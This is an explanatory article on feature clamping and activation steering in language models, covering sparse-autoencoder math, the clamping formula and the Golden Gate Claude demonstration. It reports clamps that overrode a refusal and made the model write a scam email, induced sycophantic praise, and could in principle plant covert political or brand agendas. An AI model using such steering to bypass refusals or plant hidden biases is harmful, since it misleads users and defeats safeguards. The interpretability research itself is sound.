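# Feature clamping in language models: Golden Gate Claude, installed fixations and hidden agendas

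## Background: features and sparse autoencoders

Feature clamping changes a language model's behavior by holding one quantity inside the network at a chosen value while the model runs, whatever the user types. In the best-known case, from May 2024, Anthropic clamped a quantity that tracks mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge inside its production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model began to bring up the bridge in almost every conversation, though nobody had retrained it or told it to.

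A fixation on a bridge is harmless, but a company, or an intruder with access to its servers, could in principle use the same method to make a model fixate on a political attitude or a brand. How well that would work, and whether the model would have an agenda or only a verbal habit, depends a good deal on what is clamped and how researchers found it.

### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and its units are the network's neurons.

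Both parts read from the token's running vector, called the residual stream, and add the result of their computation back into it. At any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, so a change at a middle layer is available to every later layer. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The model draws one, appends it to the text and starts again.

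Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and they differ with every token. Clamping changes activations without changing the weights.

### Concepts as directions

Most work on steering assumes that a concept, such as bridges or sarcasm, corresponds to a direction in the space of the residual stream, meaning a particular pattern across all its entries. This is the linear representation hypothesis. To a first approximation, the individual entries have no meaning on their own.

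Chris Olah of Anthropic has split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, which Hewitt (2026) describes and then argues against in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The first is that concepts combine by addition, so the vector for feedback in an informal style is the feedback direction plus the informality direction. The second is that a vector's length represents the concept's intensity, so if a passage is probably but not certainly about Monday, the model adds a shorter vector in the Monday direction.

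A space with D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model deals with more than the few thousand concepts this would allow. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The number of directions that can fit while keeping every pairwise cosine below a small fixed bound grows exponentially with D. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, concepts interfere with one another, and each concept that is present also registers faintly along the directions of others. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at a time, which is true of most text.

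Both hypotheses are working assumptions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built on them in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the bridge demonstration, while conceding that the theory had not been tested much. Hewitt showed where it can fail by training one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third.

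These vectors come from a deliberate search, and Hewitt grants that other directions may behave linearly, but sees no reason to think the directions found by the usual methods are more natural than these. The result about length is the most worrying for clamping, because a clamp often pushes a feature well past any value it reaches on ordinary text. It is an assumption that ten times as much of a direction means ten times as much of the concept.

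### The sparse autoencoder

If this picture is right, each residual vector is a mixture of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set without knowing in advance what it contains. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to break activations into parts and rebuild them from those parts. The directions it learns are called its features.

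Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the residual stream at one token and one layer, a vector of D numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages D. The SAE has F features, with F much larger than D. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of D learned weights, and its product with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activations point the way this feature looks for. The learned number $a_i$ shifts the threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

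$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's own direction in the residual stream, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. (When an engineer clamps a feature, this decoder direction is what grows or shrinks in the stream.) Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

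$$L = \mathrm{mean}\big[\, |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\, ( f_1 |\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2 |\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F |\mathbf{d}_F| ) \,\big]$$

The mean is taken over the training activations, and the upright bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the values of all the features, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, and Templeton and colleagues used a value of 5.

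Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct everything by activating many features at once, in combinations that no one could interpret. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so the SAE tends to explain each token with a handful of features that fit well. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction because the SAE could otherwise halve every $f_i$, double the length of every direction, and lower the penalty without changing the output. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues report a feature's activation as $f_i$ times the length of its direction, and they later express clamping strength on this scale.

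The sparsity penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as the number of active features, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are active. A deeper problem is that neither term in the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy and say that no one has a ground truth to check a dictionary against.

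### What a label describes

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To label a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's value at every token, and read the passages where the value was highest. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all the passages that activated it most strongly were about the bridge. No team can label millions of features by hand, so another language model often reads the passages and writes the label.

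Templeton and colleagues checked a few labels more closely. For each feature, they gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, roughly a thousand examples on which the feature fired and had it score how well the label fit each one, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (an exact fit). Strong activations scored well and weak ones less so. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. It also fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. They found it harder to measure how much of the text about a concept its feature misses.

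All of this concerns when a feature fires. Only an intervention can show what the later layers do with it. Templeton and colleagues examined both for a feature that represents errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose. They then changed the feature's value, and in this case the effects were what one would expect from its label. When they forced it high on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

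The effect of turning a feature up need not match the description of when it activates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of an Anthropic fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so anyone who relied on it when turning the neuron up would be surprised by the result. Although this is a neuron rather than an SAE feature, labels for SAE features come from the same kind of evidence. Templeton and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the ways their own method could mislead, though they had seen no case of it.

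### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layers, so working with it takes less compute, and because it combines information that several earlier layers may each have written in part.

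| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries therefore miss up to 35% of the variance in the residual stream at that layer. The last column of the table shows what Anthropic's researchers call feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks up into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. How finely the features divide concepts therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

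*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that even its largest dictionary was far from complete, probably by orders of magnitude. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often were more likely to have features. A dictionary with N working features had roughly even odds of containing one for a concept that appears once in N tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need something like a billion features. A small brand or a local politician may well have no feature of its own, so there would be no single feature to clamp for it. The model may still represent it through a combination of broader features. For example, "large city, not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

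Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in all the layers by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had. No one has produced such a catalog. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had since moved away from full decomposition as its main aim, mostly because present-day safety work had become more urgent.

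### The 2026 dispute over neurons

The case for SAEs starts from the belief that a network's individual neurons are too muddled to interpret. Templeton and colleagues supported this belief by finding that randomly chosen features were markedly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative firing separately, have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job.

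Shone and Dunlap support a narrower version. They found that what a neuron adds to the stream reflected two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron like the "John" one, which serves unrelated topics on different occasions. One critic, inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost intact, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This is evidence against the idea that a few neurons explain each token, but it does not test the 90% figure.

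Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the output directions of neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. Someone who wanted to bias an open model might then use an existing neuron instead of an SAE.

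## How clamping a feature works, step by step

To clamp a feature, an engineer interrupts the model's computation at one layer, changes the residual stream's component along one direction, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Templeton and colleagues describe the procedure in a short methods appendix, and it reduces to a formula that one can check by hand.

### The procedure

Take the residual vector $\mathbf{x}$ at some token, at the layer whose activations the SAE learned to reconstruct. It is the sum of two parts:

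$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the error term, meaning whatever the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ misses. The engineer chooses a feature $i$ and a number $c$ (a plain number, unrelated to the constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ in the decoder formula). The clamp then takes four steps:

1. Run the encoder on $\mathbf{x}$ to get every feature's value, and work out the reconstruction and the error term.
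2. Replace $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ with $c$, leave all the other values alone, and run the decoder again.
3. Add the error term back, unchanged.
4. Hand the result to the next layer in place of $\mathbf{x}$.

Templeton and colleagues do this for every input and at every token position, so the clamp acts on both the user's prompt and the model's response. Without the error term, the later layers would receive only the edited reconstruction and lose everything the SAE had missed. Nobody could then tell whether a change in behavior came from the feature or from the lost information.

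The new reconstruction differs from the old one in a single term, which was $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ and is now $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Everything else cancels:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

So a clamp is a push along the feature's decoder direction, and the push is smaller where the feature is already active. The millions of other features no longer appear in the formula, so even a very incomplete dictionary can supply a good clamp if this one direction is good.

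The clamp fixes how much of the feature the decoder adds to the stream. If the encoder were run again on $\mathbf{x}'$, the feature's activation might not be exactly $c$, because its encoder weights and decoder direction can differ. The activations of other features whose encoder weights overlap with $\mathbf{d}_i$ would also change.

### A worked example, and the difference from adding

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries and the vector at some token were (6, 8, 0). Let the feature be the third coordinate, so that its direction is (0, 0, 1) and its value is simply the third entry. Its highest value on sample text is 0.5, and the engineer clamps it at ten times that, so $c = 5$. The formula gives

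$$(6, 8, 0) + (5 - 0)\,(0, 0, 1) = (6, 8, 5)$$

The first two entries, which stand for everything else the model has computed about this token, do not change. At another token, the feature is already at 0.5, and the vector is (6, 8, 0.5). The clamp adds only 4.5 there, so the third entry again ends at 5.

Much other work on steering uses a simpler operation that adds a fixed multiple of the direction, regardless of the feature's activation: $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. With $\alpha = 5$, the feature ends at 5 on the first token, as it does under the clamp, but at 5.5 on the second.

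The two methods have the same effect wherever the feature is inactive, and a feature about one particular topic is inactive on nearly all text. Even on that topic, a clamp at ten times the maximum differs from adding by at most a tenth of the amount added, as long as the feature stays within its observed range. The difference matters more at low strengths, because a clamp can then turn the feature down, as a clamp at 0.2 would at the second token.

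*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes clamping as Anthropic's usual choice and adding as common elsewhere. Adding did better on average in its own tests. It also tests a "minimum clamp", which raises the feature to the target but never lowers it. The clamp in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) acts only where the feature is already active. This suits making a model forget a subject, but it could not make a model bring up a subject unprompted. The table gives the third entry after each operation.

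| Operation | Feature reads 0 | Feature reads 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Clamp at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum clamp at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clamp at 5 only where active | 0 | 5 |
| Clamp at −1 | −1 | −1 |

The clamping formula doesn't require an SAE. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) take a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, measure how far each token's activations already point along it, and add just enough of the direction to reach a target value. This calculation has the same form as the clamping formula, but uses a simple projection instead of the encoder. Their method leaves a token unchanged if its activations already meet the target, and in their tests it reduced the model's general ability less than adding a fixed vector at every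 token.

### Negative clamping

An SAE's encoder never outputs a value below zero, but an engineer can still choose a negative $c$. The formula then adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction at every token, which pushes even tokens unrelated to the concept away from it. Clamping at zero only removes whatever amount of the feature is present, so it changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

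Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on dialogue involving assistants and clamped it at minus two times its maximum. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet who it was, it answered that it was a person there to help, instead of introducing itself as an AI made by Anthropic. They also extended their experiment with the code error feature, clamped at minus five times its maximum, by ending the faulty code with the symbol that marks where a new line can be entered. The model then rewrote the function without the bug, but this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

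It is less clear what a negative feature value means in general, because the SAE never produced negative values during training.

Turning a behavior off may also be harder than turning one on. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) accompanied a public demo that let people steer the open model Llama-3-8B by the same procedure, including the error term. Goodfire found that one feature was normally enough to strengthen a behavior, but that blocking a behavior often took several. Its SAE had learned "echo" features, which fire on similar inputs. Goodfire also suspects self-repair, in which the rest of the network restores a removed feature.

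### How strong the clamp has to be

Templeton and colleagues give $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training text, so no feature exceeds 1 on that text. They typically needed values above 1 to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. The strength needed varied by feature. For the code error feature, 3 was enough. Setting an addition feature to 5 made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. Setting a scam email feature to 10 made the model write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write.

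They suspect such values are necessary because a clamp changes only one feature, while related features activate together on real text. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge would normally also activate features for tourist attractions or other places in San Francisco, so a clamp on the bridge feature has to make up for their absence.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. For features related to refusing harmful requests, the researchers looked for the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions had close neighbors in the dictionary tended to need less strength than isolated ones. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and was about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of −1 would mean that a more crowded feature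 always needed less strength.

Their explanation is that a push of size $\alpha$ along one direction also moves the stream along each neighboring direction, by about $\alpha$ times the cosine similarity, so clamping a feature with many close neighbors also strengthens some of them. This fits Anthropic's suspicion, but that suspicion was about how often features fire together, which added little to the prediction. Khan and colleagues measured this on only 99 prompts, and many of the features never fired on them, so the result is weak evidence either way.

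If the problem is that the features that usually accompany the clamped one are missing, an engineer could add them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining features with similar representations. Interventions can also work without extreme values. Goodfire changed Llama's answers using values between minus and plus the observed maximum, though it first used an attribution method to pick out features that were already influencing the answer.

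Clamping a feature to around 100 times its maximum activation typically made Claude 3 Sonnet produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. This is probably due to normalization. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly standard size before each part of a layer uses it, so only the vector's direction matters.

In the worked example, the original vector (6, 8, 0) has length 10. Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum gives (6, 8, 5), which rescales to about (5.4, 7.2, 4.5) at length 10, so the original content still dominates. Clamping it at 100 times its maximum gives (6, 8, 50), which rescales to about (1.2, 1.6, 9.8), so the later layers receive little besides the feature.

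Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the strength of an added vector grows without bound, the model's prediction for the next token stops depending on the prompt and depends only on the vector. When they steered a range of models toward joy at a very high strength, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". If the same few tokens are the most likely at every step, one would expect endless repetition. They studied adding rather than clamping, but the limit is the same because $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ stays fixed while $c$ grows.

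In a simplified model for moderate strengths, most tokens become more likely as the strength rises, up to a point, and then less likely. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the text still makes sense. The position of the peaks depends on the prompt, so a strength that works well in one conversation may be too weak or too strong in another.

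### Steering before Golden Gate Claude

Clamping is older than the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable. When they fixed that unit at +1 for every step, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it wrote mostly negative ones. This method depended on a single unit happening to track the concept.

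Later researchers built the direction they wanted. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a frozen model produce a given sentence, so each sentence needed its own search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed a vector without a search. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations while it processed other text.

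They also produced a fixation on a topic, about nine months before Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A vector from a single pair of prompts contains a lot of noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with two answers, one showing a behavior such as sycophancy and the other its opposite. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt to encourage the behavior, or subtracted it to discourage the behavior. Llama 2 agreed that eating only dessert was a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and advised against it when they subtracted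 the vector. They too found that large multipliers made the text worse.

Both methods require someone to choose the concept in advance and write examples of it. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it produces millions of directions at once, including some that nobody would have thought to look for.

Templeton and colleagues ran a small comparison of feature steering and contrast vectors. They took seven features that had steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully and that they could find from one or two examples. They then built a contrast vector for each concept from the same examples and tuned its strength by hand. The vector worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature steered the model usefully for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

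The comparison's design favors features. It includes only cases where feature steering had already worked, and it uses one or two examples to make each vector, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that such vectors may do as well or better with more data. The result mainly shows that a feature is convenient for someone who has the dictionary but little data.

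### Choosing a direction by its effects

SAEs are trained, and their features labeled, without regard to what happens when someone turns a feature up. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to fire on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. On closer inspection, the feature fired only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

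Their method, SAE-targeted steering, uses the SAE to measure effects instead of supplying the direction. They steered the model with each of 50,000 vectors in turn, let it write, and passed the finished text back through the model to see which features fired more than they do on unsteered text. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts these changes from the steering vector $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{s}M + \mathbf{b}$$

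Each entry of $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the predicted change in one feature. Column $j$ of the matrix $M$, written $M_j$, is the direction that raises feature $j$ most efficiently, and $\mathbf{b}$ collects the changes that the formula predicts whichever vector one adds. To target feature $j$, they use

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{|M_j|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{|M\mathbf{b}|}$$

The second term subtracts the direction associated with those common side effects. Chalnev and colleagues compared the three kinds of vector on nine topics, using another language model to score each text for coherence and how well it stuck to the topic. The targeted vectors did best on seven of the nine. For London, the targeted vector's best combined score was 0.54, compared with 0.05 for a contrast vector and 0.01 for the SAE feature's own direction. Neither of the other two produced mentions of London, even at high strength.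 The texts were short continuations by a model without chat training, and on the larger Gemma-2-9B, contrast vectors sometimes did better.

An easier remedy is to test existing features and keep those that work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly register patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly influence the next token. It scores each feature by intervening on it and checking whether the tokens associated with it become more likely. Features with high scores steer the model better. Both remedies still depend on what the dictionary contains. If a small brand has no feature, an engineer would have to go back to writing examples.

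## Golden Gate Claude: what the model did and why the bridge appeared everywhere

The Golden Gate Bridge has its own feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, so Anthropic did not have this problem with it. Templeton and colleagues published their paper on May 21, 2024, and reported that the model began to describe itself as the bridge when they clamped that feature at ten times its maximum. Later that week, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the feature turned up, on its public website. Anyone could talk to it by clicking a small bridge logo, and it stayed online for about 24 hours.

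The announcement does not give the clamp value for the public version. It may not have been ten, so the answers users published do not necessarily show what happens at the strength the paper describes.

### Evidence that the feature tracks the bridge

A feature that fires on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge might represent the words "Golden Gate", San Francisco, or bridges in general, rather than that particular bridge. The dictionary has separate features for several of these. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired most strongly. The next four were a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

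Templeton and colleagues took the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had a higher average activation on these sentences than any other feature in the dictionary. It also ranked first for a photograph of the bridge, once they excluded features that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift and so probably respond to images in general. A feature tied to English spelling would not have ranked first in either case.

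Claude 3 Opus's scores support the label at the upper end of the feature's normal range. But no ordinary text produces a value of ten times the maximum, so these tests cannot show what such a value represents in the model.

The feature's nearest neighbors in the dictionary are also related to the bridge. Anthropic lists Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* among the closest. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist regions on other continents are further still. Because the nearest features are so close in meaning, strongly clamping the bridge feature probably brings in some other San Francisco concepts too.

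### What people saw

Anthropic reports that when users asked Golden Gate Claude how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When they asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to say that it looked like the bridge.

In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking the model to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it said suited the bird's orange color and "beautiful suspension cables". The model also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, with instructions to wipe away any fog, pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination" and let it dry, after which pedestrians could still walk across. In both answers the model kept to the form of the request but gave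 the pelican and the pretzels properties of the bridge.

riceissa (2024) posted a longer conversation, from May 24, in full in *golden gate claude, round 1*. The user proposed a game in which the model must not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. The model agreed, promising not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". When the user asked how it was, it talked about low fog that had cleared and the wind in the bay area. When the user asked who it was, it brought up San Francisco's landmarks, and the user declared the game lost. They tried again, and the user asked where it was located. It eventually described the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. It conceded each loss cheerfully, though earlier in the conversation it had denied being fixated on the bridge.

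The user's instructions also kept naming the bridge, so the topic would have been present in that conversation even without the clamp, and there is no parallel conversation with the ordinary model for comparison. Still, avoiding a named topic while answering "how are you doing today?" is easy, and the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet would be very unlikely to fail this way.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, collected reactions from social media. Many people were delighted. Jonathan Mannhart found it motivating to talk with a model that sounded so excited about its subject, and thought a milder version, focused on a topic the user chose, could help people learn. Another user, Jskf, objected that besides steering the model toward a topic, the clamp made it misread questions, and wanted a slider for the clamp value.

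In UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), a lab member describes giving Claude 3 Opus a selection of Golden Gate Claude's answers, presented as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asking for a diagnosis. Opus listed perseveration (returning to one subject after the conversation has moved on) and confabulation, along with preserved grammar and fluency. The framing invited this kind of diagnosis, so the result isn't evidence that the model's behavior resembled dementia. But the list describes the transcripts quite well. The sentences were well formed and usually had something to do with the question, but the content kept returning to the bridge.

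How often this happened is unknown. Anthropic said "most queries" in one announcement and "almost any query" in the other but gave no count, and people tend to post the funniest answers they get, so posted answers are not a reliable guide. Measurements come only from later work, such as an attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge.

### Why the bridge came up in nearly every answer

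The bridge feature is off at almost every token of ordinary text, but the clamp turns it on at all of them, including the commas, the word "dollars" and the position where the model begins its reply. If a user asks how to spend $10, the model has computed a representation of the question by the middle layer, and the clamp then adds the bridge to every part of it. In the paper's version, the added signal is ten times as strong as the one the most bridge-related passage in the sample would produce.

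The bridge feature is clamped at every token, so when the layers above the clamp attend to earlier tokens, they take in the feature from those as well. This follows from the architecture, but Templeton and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect comes through attention and how much comes from the clamp at the current token.

We have to infer more about how the later layers use the signal. The simplest account is that they respond as they would to a real passage about the bridge, and so continue the text as if the bridge were already under discussion. During training, strong values along this direction occurred with text about the bridge. Nothing marks the component added by the clamp as different from the output of earlier layers, although its unusual size might in principle reveal that it was added.

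The feature might instead raise the probability of a set of words, such as "Golden", "fog" and "orange", without changing how the model interprets the conversation. The answers fit this explanation less well, though they don't rule it out. The model seems to have picked the aspect of the bridge that suited each request, with a toll for the question about money, a car for the love story and pedestrians for the recipe. But higher word probabilities could explain some of that too, because a question about spending money already makes "toll" more likely, and the clamp might only have raised its probability enough for it to appear.

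A different feature provides better evidence for this. Templeton and colleagues clamped the addition feature and prompted the model with code for a function that multiplies two numbers. The model gave the sum as the result and also explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The clamp had changed the model's account of what it had read, which is also what Jskf complained about.

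The model's own writing then adds to the effect. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so after one sentence about the bridge, the conversation really is about the bridge. The clamp holds its feature at the same value whatever the text contains, but the words now activate other features, such as those for San Francisco, famous landmarks and the phrase "Golden Gate", which the clamp alone had at most raised slightly. The words also affect the layers below the clamp for the first time, because the clamp can influence those layers only through text the model has already written.

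A language model takes its own earlier output as input, but it is uncertain how much this feedback contributed to Golden Gate Claude's behavior. One could test this by removing the clamp after the first sentence about the bridge and measuring how quickly the model returned to the original subject, but Templeton and colleagues report no such test.

The same reasoning may explain why the model kept losing riceissa's game. The clamp acts at every token, while an instruction not to mention the bridge appears at one point in the conversation and influences later tokens only if the model attends to it and gives it enough weight. The instruction also mentions the bridge, so attending to it brings in more information about the bridge.

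### Why a feature for a place changed the model's account of itself

Clamping the feature changed how Claude 3 Sonnet described itself. When asked "what is your physical form?", the model normally replies that it has none because it is an AI model. Anthropic reports that with the feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

A language model produces statements about itself as it produces any other text, by predicting tokens from the residual stream. Its self-description seems to draw on fairly ordinary concepts. Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?" and looked for the features that fired most strongly, excluding any that also fired on a similar question about the weather. They found features for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped, employees in service jobs, people who say they are fine without meaning it, and fictional characters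 who discover that they are fictional. They caution against reading much into the list, because a feature related to emotions, for example, may fire when the model is about to say that it has none.

Changing a single feature can also change how the model describes itself. Clamping one feature at minus two led the model to call itself a person. That feature fires on dialogue and on the notion of an assistant, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" speculates that it helps represent the assistant character that Anthropic trained Claude to play.

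The concepts the model uses to answer "what are you?" therefore sit in the same vector as the concept of the bridge, and the later layers have to produce one reply from the mixture. A question about physical form asks for an object with a shape, and the clamp makes the bridge, a very large object with a famous shape, the most prominent thing in the conversation. If a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge and someone in it describes their physical form in the first person, the speaker is most likely the bridge. This is a guess at the mechanism, since Templeton and colleagues show the answer but don't trace how the model arrived at it.

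If the guess is right, well-rehearsed answers should hold up better under the clamp, and riceissa's transcript is consistent with this, though it is only one conversation. When the user asked "who are you?", the model said it was Claude, made by Anthropic. It said it was particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge but had no physical form, so the clamp did not reliably make the model identify as the bridge. The answer may differ from the paper's example because the question was worded differently, because the public version had a weaker clamp, or by chance, since the model samples its answers.

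### The other clamps in the paper

Templeton and colleagues steered the model with many features besides the bridge. The responses below show how different the effects can be.

| Feature | Clamp (multiple of maximum) | Prompt | Usual response | Response under the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | What is your physical form? | None, as an AI model | The bridge itself |
| Code errors | 3 | Correct code that adds 1 and 2 | No error | An invented error message |
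| Addition | 5 | Code that multiplies 1 by 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | The saying is old | The user is a genius |
| Dialogue and assistants | −2 | Who are you? | An AI from Anthropic | A person there to help |

The invented error message looks authentic, with a file path and a line number, but it describes a failure to add two integers, which Python can do. The clamp apparently caused the later layers to act as if an error had occurred, so the model invented one. The pelican with suspension cables is a similar kind of failure.

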